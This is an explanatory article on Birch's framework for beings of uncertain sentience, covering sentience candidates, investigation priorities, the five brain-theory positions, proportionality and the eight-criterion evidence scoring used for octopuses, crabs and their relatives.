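# Sentience Candidates and Investigation Priorities

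## What the two categories are and where they came from

Sentience candidates and investigation priorities are two categories of beings whose capacity to suffer is in doubt. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed them in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for decision-makers who must act before anyone has settled what, if anything, these beings feel. Such decision-makers include ministers drafting animal welfare law and companies starting a new kind of farm. Most of the disputed cases are animals, especially fishes and invertebrates. Birch also applies the categories to patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury, fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems.

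The scheme is meant for cases like those of crabs and farmed fly larvae. Cooks commonly drop live crabs into boiling water. Insect farms rear black soldier fly larvae for protein and kill them before they become adults. An official considering whether the law should restrict either practice might first ask scientists whether the animal is sentient, but for both animals, nobody knows. Researchers disagree about which brain structures sentience requires, and according to several serious theories, no invertebrate has them. That disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and both practices continue in the meantime.

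"Nobody knows" also leaves out a difference between the crab and the larva that matters to the official. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, describe experiments in which hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells and were less likely to abandon a high-quality shell, as if weighing the shock against the loss. There is also an obvious precaution to discuss, stunning a crab before cooking it. There is very little evidence about the larva, whose brain is still developing, and a farmer who wanted to treat it better would have little guidance. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, therefore recommends replacing "Is it sentient?" with a question people can answer on current evidence, "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" He classifies the crab as a sentience candidate and the larva as an investigation priority.

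### Sentience, intelligence and nociception

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers call this good or bad quality valence. Browning and Birch distinguish this narrow sense of "sentience" from a broader one, the capacity for any kind of subjective experience. A being that only ever experienced something like the static on an untuned television would be sentient in the broad sense, but it would be sentient in the narrow sense only if the static felt pleasant or unpleasant.

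Birch adopts the narrow sense because much of an experience's ethical importance comes from its valence. He imagines one drug that makes pain pleasant without making the patient less alert, and another that makes the patient drowsy while the pain feels as bad as before. The first would transform medicine, while the second would leave the patient with much the same claim to help.

Intelligence is a separate property from sentience. A being could conceivably reason well and feel nothing, or suffer badly and hardly reason at all. Birch does allow that intelligence makes sentience easier to investigate, because a clever animal such as an octopus can perform more of the tasks that experimenters use to look for it. A lack of impressive behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an animal feels nothing. Brain size is also a poor guide to sentience. Most of the neurons in a human brain are in the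 cerebellum, which helps to control movement and appears to contribute nothing to conscious experience.

Nociception, the detection of actual or potential damage to the body by specialised receptors, is easier to confuse with sentience because in humans it usually triggers pain. But a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling anything, and even nematode worms with fewer than four hundred neurons have nociception. Nociceptors are a basic prerequisite for pain, but Birch gives their presence in an animal little weight on its own, much as light receptors in an eye are poor evidence of conscious sight.

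Suffering can also occur without ordinary pain. Some people with sepsis report a terrible feeling of impending doom that, unlike ordinary pain, does not feel like an injury at a particular place in the body. An animal with few nociceptors might suffer in a similar way, and it might also feel fear or frustration.

### The definitions

Birch writes both definitions for a "system", a word loose enough to cover an animal, a piece of tissue or a computer. A system is a sentience candidate if there is a body of evidence that meets two requirements:

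- it makes sentience a realistic possibility, and policymakers whose decisions affect the system would be irresponsible to ignore it;
- it is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions.

A "realistic possibility" of sentience requires positive evidence, judged against the range of theories that researchers can credibly defend. He doesn't ask for certainty, or even for evidence that the system is probably sentient. But he does ask for more than an inability to rule sentience out, because the theory of sentience is so immature that nobody can conclusively rule it out anywhere, and every living cell would qualify. He openly accepts that the word "irresponsible" brings in a value judgement. Deciding that evidence has become too strong to ignore is partly scientific and partly ethical.

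The demand for rich evidence rules out some animals that might otherwise seem strong contenders. Some jumping spiders appear to plan detours, choosing an unbroken path to their prey over a shorter one with a gap. Birch finds this suggestive but does not count spiders as candidates, because the evidence is too thin to support a discussion of what anyone should do for them.

How rich the evidence must be is a matter of judgement, and Birch's own use of the test is open to challenge. In 2022 Browning and Birch observed that there was no evidence on insects comparable to the evidence on humane slaughter in mammals. In 2024 Birch classed all adult insects as candidates, relying heavily on a brain structure they share. A stricter reader of his definition could keep bees and fruit flies in the class and remove the other insects, and he concedes that a different panel of experts might do so.

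An investigation priority is a system that falls short of being a sentience candidate but could plausibly be recognised as one after further investigation. Human activity must also affect it in ways that may call for precautions if it were a candidate. On this wording, the second requirement excludes a worm that nobody farms, catches, poisons or experiments on, however intriguing its behaviour. The word "priority" reflects the danger of continuing such activities without knowing whether the system is sentient.

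Everything else belongs to neither category, and Birch's examples include plants, single-celled organisms and body parts such as a spinal cord disconnected from the brain. A patient whose brain has died is not a sentience candidate either, even though the heart may beat for a while, because no credible theory locates sentience in what remains. Doctors and courts already act on that judgement when they permit organ donation. A being can move into one of the categories if the evidence changes, and Birch challenges researchers who believe in plant sentience to produce results in plants like those that have changed minds about invertebrates.

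Sorting a being then takes at most two steps:

1. Ask whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility, and whether it is rich enough to guide precautions. If both hold, the being is a sentience candidate.
2. If either fails, ask whether research could plausibly bring the being to that point, and whether people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. If both hold, it is an investigation priority. If not, it is neither.

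The crab stops at step 1. The larva goes on to step 2 and meets both conditions, because studies of its brain and behaviour could plausibly make it a sentience candidate and because farms already rear and kill it. A bean plant meets only one condition. Farmers affect it enormously, but it has no brain or anything that works like one, and no result so far suggests that research would make it a candidate.

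### Proportionality

Calling the crab a candidate obliges the official to consider which precautions would be proportionate, but it does not settle what to do about boiling water. Proportionate precautions do enough to reduce the risk of suffering without going too far, given how serious the risk is and how great a burden the precautions impose. Birch considers a precaution proportionate if it passes four tests. First, it should be permissible in principle, which means that it violates no absolute human right and does not deeply offend a society's shared values. Second, it should be adequate, reducing the risk to an acceptable level or, where nothing can do that, to as low a level as any permissible option would. Third, it should be reasonably necessary, imposing no harm or burden beyond what adequacy requires. Fourth, it should be consistent with the treatment of comparable risks and animals,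 unless there is a good reason for the difference. Sometimes no precaution will pass. For example, if evidence one day made candidates of the dust mites in carpets, people might still conclude that there was nothing sensible to do for them.

### From one threshold to two

The scheme began with a single threshold. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) tried to make precise the familiar advice that lawmakers should give an animal the benefit of the doubt when the evidence of its sentience is inconclusive. He proposed two rules, BAR and ACT. BAR set the threshold of evidence, and ACT directed lawmakers to protect the animals that met it.

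The standard of evidence was deliberately low. The rule, which the philosopher Heather Browning (2017) quotes in her commentary on the proposal, applied to whole orders of animals. An order is a large grouping such as the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. An order qualified if experiments of normal scientific quality gave statistically significant evidence of "at least one credible indicator of sentience" in at least one of its species. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, so one such result in one kind of crab could in principle bring all of them under the law.

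More than twenty commentaries followed, and they disagreed about the rule. Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, thought the threshold was too easy to cross and wanted the rule to require one more indicator. Rachael Brown thought it was too rigid because it excluded a case where precaution would be reasonable, when several weak lines of evidence point towards sentience but none is statistically significant alone.

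In his reply, *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) kept the general approach but changed ACT. He now allowed that when an animal shows only one credible indicator, the right response may sometimes be to study it urgently, not to protect it at once. This amendment is a recognisable early form of the investigation priority category, which he named and defined seven years later.

A practical test came in 2021, when the UK government asked a team under Birch to review the evidence of sentience in decapods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. The team reviewed more than three hundred studies, assessed the animals against eight criteria, and stated its confidence that each group met each one. It found strong evidence for octopuses, reasonably good evidence for crabs, and little for penaeid shrimps, a family that includes the world's most commercially important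 farmed shrimp. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, treat the result of the review as a standard for deciding when precautions may be warranted.

The government, however, had to decide simply which animals its new animal welfare law would cover. The team offered it a choice between covering all decapods and covering only the suborder that contains crabs, lobsters and crayfish. It recommended covering them all, partly because officials in every department would have to apply the law and hardly anyone outside zoology knows the names of the suborders. Ministers agreed, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 gave penaeid shrimps the same status as crabs, despite much weaker evidence that they are sentient. This was sensible drafting, but a law that only includes or excludes animals cannot distinguish those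 that people know how to protect from those that they urgently need to study. Under Birch's 2024 scheme, crabs are sentience candidates and penaeid shrimps are an investigation priority.

Birch could have kept one category and lowered the bar for entering it, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Browning and Birch point out that wrongly treating decapods as unfeeling would let practices that cause immense suffering to billions of animals continue unregulated, while wrongly treating them as sentient would impose unnecessary rules on some businesses. The first mistake looks far worse, and R. H. Bradshaw had even suggested assuming that all animals are sentient, with or without evidence. Browning and Birch thought this less extreme than it sounds, provided the assumption governs policy and leaves the scientific question open. Policymakers could then address welfare risks without first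 settling whether the animals are sentient, and use the evidence to design precautions.

For many animals, though, there is hardly any evidence on which to base precautions, so Birch declined to loosen the definition. He wants the label "sentience candidate" to start a discussion of precautions that evidence can inform. If it also covered animals about which almost nothing is known, policymakers would have to guess what might help. He thinks the missing evidence should be gathered urgently, and the category of investigation priority marks the animals that need this research. He would still give them some protection in the meantime. Without that proviso, the argument from the worse mistake would remain a strong objection to his position.

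A precaution based on a guess could do harm. For example, a farm might kill fly larvae as early as possible because older larvae are more likely to be sentient than younger ones. Younger larvae are smaller, so the farm would have to rear and kill far more of them to produce the same amount of protein. If the young larvae turned out to be sentient, the precaution could have increased the total suffering.

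## Deciding whether sentience is a realistic possibility

Before an official can decide whether sentience is a realistic possibility in crabs, someone has to decide which theories of sentience to take seriously. On some theories only primates can suffer, while on others even an insect might. Birch doubts that research will ever settle the dispute as it settled the structure of DNA. He instead looks for a list of positions that researchers could agree deserve attention when a practical decision depends on the answer, even if they still disagree about which position is right.

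Birch calls agreement on such a list a scientific meta-consensus, a term he takes from political theory. Politicians who cannot agree on a policy may still agree about which options are reasonable and which of those are more radical. Birch argues that scientists could similarly accept a range of five positions about the brain, which he calls R1 to R5.

### The five positions

The positions differ over which parts of the brain are necessary for sentience. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain. The granular prefrontal cortex is part of the frontal lobe, is much larger in primates, and is strongly linked to planning and self-control. The midbrain lies deeper, at the top of the brainstem, and all vertebrates have one.

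| Position | What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex | Primates only |
| R2 | Mechanisms that only the mammalian neocortex has | Mammals only |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or other brain mechanisms that do a relevantly similar job | Mammals, and others with suitable mechanisms, perhaps including birds |
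| R4 | Midbrain mechanisms that integrate information, with no need for a neocortex | Vertebrates only |
| R5 | Those midbrain mechanisms, or others that do a relevantly similar job | Vertebrates, and perhaps some invertebrates, such as insects |

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defends a version of R1, on which consciousness depends on a sophisticated kind of thought. Joseph LeDoux has at times seemed sympathetic to R1, but in recent work he links the primate mechanisms only to the more demanding kinds of consciousness. He allows that many more animals may have a simpler kind, which Birch considers closer to sentience. Supporters of R2 include Stuart Hameroff, who thinks that certain large neurons in the neocortex have special properties that let them support consciousness. If so, a bird's brain might not support consciousness, because it has a different structure.

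Many of the best-known theories fit R3. According to the global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its own subsystems. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent, gives the prefrontal cortex a central part in how humans do this, but accepts that other animals might do it in a simpler way, using different mechanisms. Björn Merker and Jaak Panksepp give the midbrain the central role and do not choose between R4 and R5. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extend the idea to insects, which puts them in R5. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt do the same, although in 2017 Mallatt wanted Birch to demand more evidence before protecting an animal, which shows that someone can hold an inclusive theory of sentience and still favour a strict standard of evidence.

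The official does not have to choose among the five positions. One credible position is enough to keep the question open, but there must also be positive evidence about the animal itself. A dog has the mechanisms required by every position except R1, and a trout has those required by R4 and R5. A crab has neither a neocortex nor a vertebrate midbrain, so it could be sentient only if R3 or R5 is right and some part of its nervous system does a relevantly similar job. The eight criteria in the 2021 review for the UK government are a way to look for signs that it does.

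### Views outside the range

Birch sets aside any view stricter than R1 or more generous than R5. One of the strict views he excludes is that sentience requires natural language. People who temporarily lose language after a brain injury and then recover it can often vividly describe what they experienced without it, which is hard to explain if experience depends on language. He also excludes the view that sentience requires a mature prefrontal cortex, which would imply that babies are not sentient.

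Some of the most generous theories hold that the hindbrain or spinal cord is enough for sentience. The hindbrain includes the neuron-rich cerebellum, but people born without a cerebellum can have normal cognitive development, although they have trouble controlling their movements.

A more extreme view, biopsychism, holds that every living thing is conscious. It has serious advocates. Reber (2017), in *What if all animals are sentient?*, starts from a model that places the basis of consciousness in the cell and concludes that all animals are sentient. Thompson (2025), in *Could all life be sentient*, considers whether there are plausible, if not decisive, reasons to think that all organisms can feel. Birch does not claim to have disproved biopsychism and is content for people to explore it in a seminar room, but he does not think it has enough evidence to guide policy. His standard is close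 to the old notion of moral certainty, meaning enough confidence to act on in a grave matter.

### Two ways of failing to be a candidate

Sentience is not a realistic possibility for some beings because there is clear evidence that they have no working forebrain or midbrain, and nothing that a credible theory would count as analogous to either. A brain-dead patient is one example, since a working spinal cord is not enough for sentience on any of the five positions. When someone goes to court to stop doctors switching off a brain-dead patient's life support, the serious argument is about whether the doctors diagnosed brain death correctly, not whether the patient might feel without a working brain.

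Other beings, including many invertebrates, fail to qualify as sentience candidates because there is almost no evidence for or against their sentience. Nobody has run the experiments or studied their nervous systems closely enough to provide it.

A being is normally neither a sentience candidate nor an investigation priority if there is clear evidence that it lacks the structures, but it may be an investigation priority if the evidence is incomplete. An official who hears that an animal is not a sentience candidate should therefore ask whether anyone has looked for the structures.

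### How strong the evidence must be

Birch's standard lies between two simpler ones. The more inclusive one would protect every being whose sentience nobody can rule out. Surgeons would then have to stop taking organs from brain-dead donors, because nobody can rule out biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient. Officials would also have no way to set priorities, because a great many theories have a tiny chance of being true, and they place sentience in different parts of the body, such as the cerebellum or muscle tissue. Birch thinks that admitting them all would derail any discussion of what to do.

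A government could instead wait until a being is probably sentient, but this standard is a problem because an animal's chance of sentience depends on theories as well as on facts about the animal. Suppose a researcher gives R3 and R5 a combined probability of 40 per cent and thinks invertebrates cannot be sentient on any other view. Even impressive experiments on crabs cannot raise her estimate for crabs above 40 per cent unless they also change her mind about the theories. If the law required better than even odds, her advice would exclude every invertebrate before anyone had examined one.

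Waiting to take precautions until sentience is probable can also be cruel when the precautions are easy. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious and did not explain what they were doing. She later recovered enough to type an account, in which she said that suction through her mouth had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to get away from the pain. One case cannot show how often such presumptions are mistaken, but talking to her and relieving possible pain would have been reasonable even if her doctors had thought it unlikely that she could feel anything.

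### When too little is known to help

Birch's second condition requires the evidence to be rich enough to guide precautions. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) points out the odd result that some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates and differ only in that fewer people have studied them.

Two species of shrimp could each have a one in five chance of being sentient, yet fall into different categories on Birch's definition because one has been studied more. If biologists have spent years studying how one species responds to crowding, injury and stunning, but have hardly looked at the other, the first could be a sentience candidate while the second is an investigation priority.

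Birch imposes the condition so that nobody has to guess at precautions, as they would for the neglected shrimp. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules about how to stun the animal or how many to keep in a tank, but a weaker reason to withhold the label "sentience candidate", because some precautions require very little knowledge of the animal. A government could delay a new farm, or let it open only if the company paid for welfare research. Birch himself proposes licences for companies that want to farm investigation priorities, so he accepts that some precautions can come before rich evidence.

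Brown wanted Birch to count weak but convergent results as evidence. Under the 2024 definition, such results can count towards sentience being a realistic possibility. But a farmer may learn nothing from them about what hurts an animal, and the animal may still not qualify as a sentience candidate because they offer so little practical guidance. The definition also creates a perverse incentive, because a company that avoids studying its animals helps to keep them out of the category that calls for precautions.

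The condition is defensible as long as nobody reads the two categories as a ranking by likelihood of sentience. Many people will, because "candidate" sounds like a judgment about the animal. An assessor could reduce the confusion by publishing two findings alongside the label, one on how realistic sentience is and one on how much is known about protecting the animal. A minister would then see that the neglected shrimp missed candidate status only because too little is known about how to protect it.

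### Rival thresholds

Other philosophers would draw the line elsewhere, or would not draw one at all. Most of them write about consciousness, meaning any subjective experience, so their proposals cover more than the capacity to suffer.

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long hold that a being deserves at least some moral consideration if it has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. Sebo compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even if a given trip has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. The neglected shrimp qualifies under this rule, however little anyone knows about its welfare. The rule is also less demanding than Birch's, since "some consideration" need not involve a policy debate.

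The numerical threshold is hard to apply because officials have no accepted method for determining whether a roundworm's chance of being conscious is one in a hundred, which would bring it under the rule, or one in a hundred thousand, which would not. Philosophers also disagree about where to set the threshold. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, notes that proposals for the smallest risk worth considering range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. Birch's "realistic possibility" is vaguer than a number, but it at least bases the decision on evidence that people can inspect.

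Sebo also describes the expected weight view, which does not need a threshold. It multiplies the chance that a being is conscious by how much it could suffer if it were. If ants have a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and could suffer 10 per cent as much as humans, then the worst apparent ant pain counts about 1 per cent as much as the worst apparent human pain. This view has an advantage over Birch's categories because a small change in the evidence produces a small change in concern, whereas under a threshold it may produce a large change or none.

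But small weights can add up to surprising totals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about ten billion billion and consider a 10 per cent chance that insects have a millionth of a human's sentience. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the number alive. Bacteria would raise the same problem, with a far smaller probability and a far larger population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Sebo accepts such conclusions in principle but gives practical reasons for not acting on them yet, including doubt about whether insects' lives contain more pleasure than pain. Readers who find the totals absurd may reject the method instead.

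Weights seem most useful when someone has to trade off the interests of different animals and has reasonable estimates. A welfare law has to apply to an animal or not, so its drafters need a cut-off. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold approach of the 2021 review, while suggesting revisions that would produce fewer false positives.

Kristin Andrews would begin by presuming that all animals are conscious, mainly because she thinks this would improve the science. She expects that researchers who asked how each animal is conscious, rather than which animals are, would design better experiments and reach a secure theory sooner. They could then use that theory to test the presumption. Sebo is sympathetic, but distinguishes a working hypothesis, which scientists choose because it leads to new findings, from the hypothesis that current evidence best supports. The presumption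 may be an excellent working hypothesis about sponges, which have no neurons, but it does not give officials a reason to regulate the sponge trade. It also cannot help them choose between spending money on crabs and on larvae, since it treats both alike.

Sceptics want a higher standard. In April 2024 more than 280 researchers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped to write. They affirmed at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (2024), an opinion essay in The Transmitter, objects that the supporting evidence mostly concerns flexible behaviour, such as learning and problem-solving, which can occur without experience. For example, people with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can avoid obstacles there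 and learn to react to threats. Decapitated insects also show some signs of learning.

Blindsight is good evidence that flexible behaviour does not prove experience. But to defeat the claim that sentience is a realistic possibility, a sceptic would need to show that such behaviour does not make experience any more probable, and blindsight does not show that. The essay is more persuasive against the declaration's stronger claim that there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in birds and in mammals other than humans. Its author also worries about the reputation of consciousness science, which overstatement could well damage. That is a reason for scientists to describe their evidence carefully, but a minister can still act on carefully described evidence that falls short of proof.

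Jones (2017) argues that scientists who say they know that chickens are sentient mean that sentience is the best explanation of the evidence so far. They hold this conclusion provisionally, like any other in science. Sceptics who ask how anyone could really know that a species is sentient are demanding near-certainty, which is a stricter standard than scientists apply to other conclusions.

There is a political case for a stricter standard that does not depend on doubts about the science. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that "err on the side of caution" is incomplete advice until someone says which error to avoid. People who mainly fear hurting fish will want to restrict fishing on suggestive evidence, while those more afraid of interfering with people's livelihoods will want good evidence first. They draw on John Stuart Mill, who thought the state should restrict liberty only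 to prevent harm to others and saw that speculative harms could justify almost any restriction. Little religious freedom would survive, for example, if believers could ban other forms of worship by claiming to be harmed by them.

Birch can meet much of this concern without raising his threshold. A sentience candidate is entitled to a discussion of proportionate precautions, and that discussion should include any harm the precautions would do to people's liberty and livelihoods. A ban on all fishing might well be judged disproportionate, and a rule about how to kill the catch proportionate. But this reply works only if those conducting the discussion give that harm its proper weight, because a low threshold brings many more human activities under review.

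### Whether the standard can be neutral

Birch wants people with very different views of consciousness to be able to use his framework. In *Walking the Tightrope*, Lakhany (2026) argues that the framework cannot both remain neutral and guide action. Birch allows that a reasonable person might hold biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient. Yet he excludes plants and single-celled organisms because they lack the right kind of evidence, which a biopsychist would consider irrelevant. If Birch counts whatever any reasonable view would count, all living things become sentience candidates and the category no longer guides action. He can get useful answers by counting only the scientific evidence he favours, but then he takes a side in a dispute on which he promised to stay neutral.

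Birch's best reply is to distinguish believing a view from basing public policy on it. He thinks a biopsychist can accept R1 to R5 as the positions with enough evidence behind them today, and hope that new evidence will widen the range. Similarly, someone who believes a new drug works can accept that doctors should not prescribe it before the trials are complete.

The reply only partly answers Lakhany's objection. A drug's supporters usually agree about what a successful trial would look like, but a committed biopsychist may deny that studies of brains are the right test for plants. Birch takes a side about what counts as evidence, and it is sensible to admit this, because any rule that gives different answers for a crab and a bean plant must also take a side. His framework can still be neutral among R1 to R5, which covers most of the disagreement officials will encounter when they consult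 scientists about animals.

### Whether the meta-consensus exists

Even this more limited neutrality depends on scientists accepting the range. Daniel West's (2026) commentary on Birch's précis of the book is titled *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, and there are good grounds for asking whether the framework could work without such a meta-consensus. Birch has not surveyed researchers. He proposes the range and gives reasons why they should accept it.

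Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that Birch says his classifications rest on a meta-consensus, but then discusses reputable theorists who reject the claims involved. They also ask why he calls biopsychism speculative but not the midbrain theories, on which the case for many animals depends. They add that on more popular theories, consciousness depends on how parts of the brain connect, so the presence of a particular region may be weak evidence of consciousness. This matters for insects because Birch relies on a brain region called the central complex when he counts all adults, but not larvae, as sentience candidates.

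Part of this criticism misses Birch's point. A scientist can be convinced that R1 is true and still accept that R5 should be taken seriously, so the existence of people who reject R5 does not refute the meta-consensus. Midbrain theories are also easier to test than biopsychism. The effects of damage to particular parts of the brain can support or weaken them, just as the idea that sentience depends on the cerebellum lost support when people born without one turned out to develop otherwise normally. It is much harder to say what result would count against the idea that every cell feels. But if many specialists refused to give R5 any weight in practical decisions, Birch could no longer say that they agreed about the range, and the case for insects would seem to rest much more on his own judgement.

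The two categories could still be used without a consensus, since neither definition mentions one. A group of assessors could classify crabs by stating which theories they considered credible, what evidence supported each theory, and what each implied about crabs. Anyone who disagreed could then identify the step they rejected and show how the classification would change without it. But the assessors could not present their list as the agreed view of the field, so they would need to give the public some other reason to trust it.

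## Scoring the evidence for an animal group

Assessors are easier to trust when outsiders can see how they judged each piece of evidence. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) tried to make this possible for octopuses, crabs and their relatives in a review for the UK government. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* rates each group of animals on eight criteria and uses the ratings to give the group an overall grade.

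The review team adapted its criteria from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Under the older list, an animal got credit for having receptors for opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine, but an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. An animal also got credit for responding to harm much as a human would, which it can do by reflex. The team accepted a wider range of chemicals and set stricter tests of behaviour.

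### The eight criteria

The team treats the first four criteria as evidence about the nervous system and the other four as evidence about behaviour and cognition.

1. The animal has nociceptors, which detect possible injury. It passes if researchers find nerve cells that fire when its tissue is crushed but not when it is lightly touched.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses, as most theories of sentience require. Anatomists might show that one region receives signals from the eyes, limbs and skin.
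3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions, so that news of an injury can reach them. Researchers could establish this by following the signal from a wound into the brain.
4. Chemicals that act on the nervous system change the animal's response to harm, as they would if they were relieving pain or distress. These may be its own neurotransmitters or drugs. For example, an animal might stop grooming a wound after a local anaesthetic.
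5. It makes motivational trade-offs, which suggests that its brain weighs harms and rewards on a common scale. An animal would pass if, when equally hungry and in equal danger, it put up with the danger for good food but not for poor food.
6. It protects itself flexibly, in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the harm is. Tending or guarding the injured spot counts, but pulling away by reflex does not.
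7. It learns by association, which requires it to bring two kinds of information together. It might learn to avoid a smell that came before a shock, or find a new way to escape the shock. Merely becoming more or less sensitive to a repeated stimulus is not enough, since even jellyfish can do that.
8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured, which suggests that the injury feels bad. It might learn to give itself the drug, prefer the place where the drug is available, or choose the drug over food.

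The team considered some of the eight criteria more informative than others, and none of them proof on its own. They found criterion 8 particularly compelling but thought criterion 1 could only ever be a small part of the case. To show that the standard was reasonable, they pointed out that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

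### From confidence levels to grades

For each criterion, the team stated how confident they were that the animals met it. "Very high confidence" meant the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. "High confidence" meant the evidence convinced them, although some reasonable doubt remained. "Medium confidence" meant concerns about the reliability of the evidence kept them from high confidence. "Low confidence" meant there was little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" meant the evidence was seriously inadequate or did not exist. A low rating therefore does not mean that the animal probably fails the criterion.

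Only high and very high ratings count towards the grade.

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade | What the team advises |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience | Protection is clearly merited, and further research into sentience is not urgent |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence of sentience | Welfare law should treat the animals as sentient |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence of sentience | Welfare law may reasonably include them, for example if the evidence is stronger for close relatives |
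| 2 | Some evidence of sentience | Nobody should rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Sentience is "unknown" if studies are missing, and "unlikely" if good studies show that the other features are absent |

The team called this scheme a rule of thumb. Its most important cut-off is five of eight, because the team thought the law should treat animals that reach it as sentient, regardless of the evidence about their relatives. Fischer and colleagues observe that the cut-off had received little defence. They support it by comparing it with the weaker evidence available when the United States extended legal protection to birds in 1970.

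"Strong evidence" is not a probability, so an animal that meets five of the eight criteria does not have a 62.5 per cent chance of being sentient. Fischer and colleagues stress that no defender of the framework claims that meeting five criteria makes sentience more likely than not. Two scientists could agree on every rating for crabs and still disagree widely about how likely crabs are to be sentient, because they favour different theories of sentience.

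### Scoring octopuses and nautiluses

Biologists have studied octopuses intensively for decades, but have paid much less attention to nautiluses, their distant relatives with external shells. The team gave them these ratings in 2021:

| Criterion | Octopuses | Nautiluses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Low |
| 3. Connections between them | High | Low |
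| 4. Response to drugs or neurotransmitters | High | Low |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Medium | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Very high | Low |
| 7. Associative learning | Very high | Medium |
| 8. Valuing pain relief | High | Very low |
| Criteria that count | 7 | 1 |
| Grade | Very strong evidence | Sentience unknown |

The octopus's rating on criterion 6 is based largely on an experiment in which researchers crushed an arm of five octopuses with forceps and lightly touched an arm of four others. All five injured animals held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and three later wrapped other arms around it. The four that were only touched did neither. The evidence on criterion 3 was slightly weaker because recordings showed signals from injured tissue reaching the brain, but did not show them reaching the lobe that handles learning and memory.

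Octopuses failed to meet only criterion 5, on trade-offs, because nobody had tested it directly. Octopuses do stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones. But to demonstrate a trade-off, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the food and see whether the octopuses accepted more stings for a better meal.

For criterion 8 the team relied on a single experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook. Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid and then confined them in the chamber they had originally preferred. They later avoided that chamber and came to prefer a different one, where they had received the local anaesthetic lidocaine. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid did not change their preference.

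The team credited the nautilus with one criterion, having nociceptors, which they inferred from the presence of nociceptors in other molluscs with much simpler nervous systems. Two experiments were relevant to criterion 7. In one, twelve nautiluses saw a flash of blue light paired with food, and later responded to the light by extending their tentacles and breathing faster. Some of the results were only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. In the other, ten nautiluses got faster at leaving a bright, shallow maze through a hole marked with bubble wrap, and were still faster three weeks later. But they always started opposite the hole, so they may simply have learned which way to go.

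Most of the nautilus's other low ratings reflect missing research. For example, nobody had offered an injured nautilus pain relief, so it could not score on criterion 8. Criterion 2 is a partial exception, because anatomists know that nautiluses lack the lobe that octopuses use for learning and memory, although another part of the nautilus brain may integrate information. Running the same experiments on nautiluses as on octopuses might close much of the gap between their ratings, or might show that it reflects a real difference between the animals.

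A score can also change when researchers look again at an old experiment. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, noticed that Crook's study lacked a necessary control group of octopuses that received acid and then salt water in the second chamber. The octopuses in the study might therefore have moved to that chamber to avoid the first one, whether or not they valued the lidocaine. The researchers lowered the rating on criterion 8 to medium. The published version of their update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), credits octopuses with six criteria, which moves them from "very strong" to "strong" evidence.

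Cuttlefish rose from four criteria to six over the same period, partly because of new research. In one experiment, young cuttlefish brushed their arms over skin that researchers had injected with acid, while cuttlefish given only a sham treatment did not groom. Squid rose from four to five. The update describes their evidence as "substantial", but five criteria would have been "strong" under the 2021 cut-offs. Officials comparing reviews should therefore look at the ratings for each criterion as well as the label.

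### From a score to a category

No score automatically makes an animal a sentience candidate or an investigation priority. When Birch classified animals in 2024, he also considered how their brains are organised, how they learn, and their working memory, which holds information while an animal uses it. He could therefore count all adult insects as candidates even though researchers had scored only some insect orders.

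A candidate must also have enough evidence behind it to guide precautions, and the score measures this imperfectly. Evidence that an injured animal values an anaesthetic may help someone operating on it. But a group could score three points for its nociceptors, its brain regions and the connections between them even if nobody knew how to transport or kill it humanely.

Scores are even less adequate for identifying investigation priorities, because none of the criteria concerns human activity. If companies farm only one of two barely studied groups, that group alone might be a priority, even if both have the same score.

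### What non-conscious systems can do

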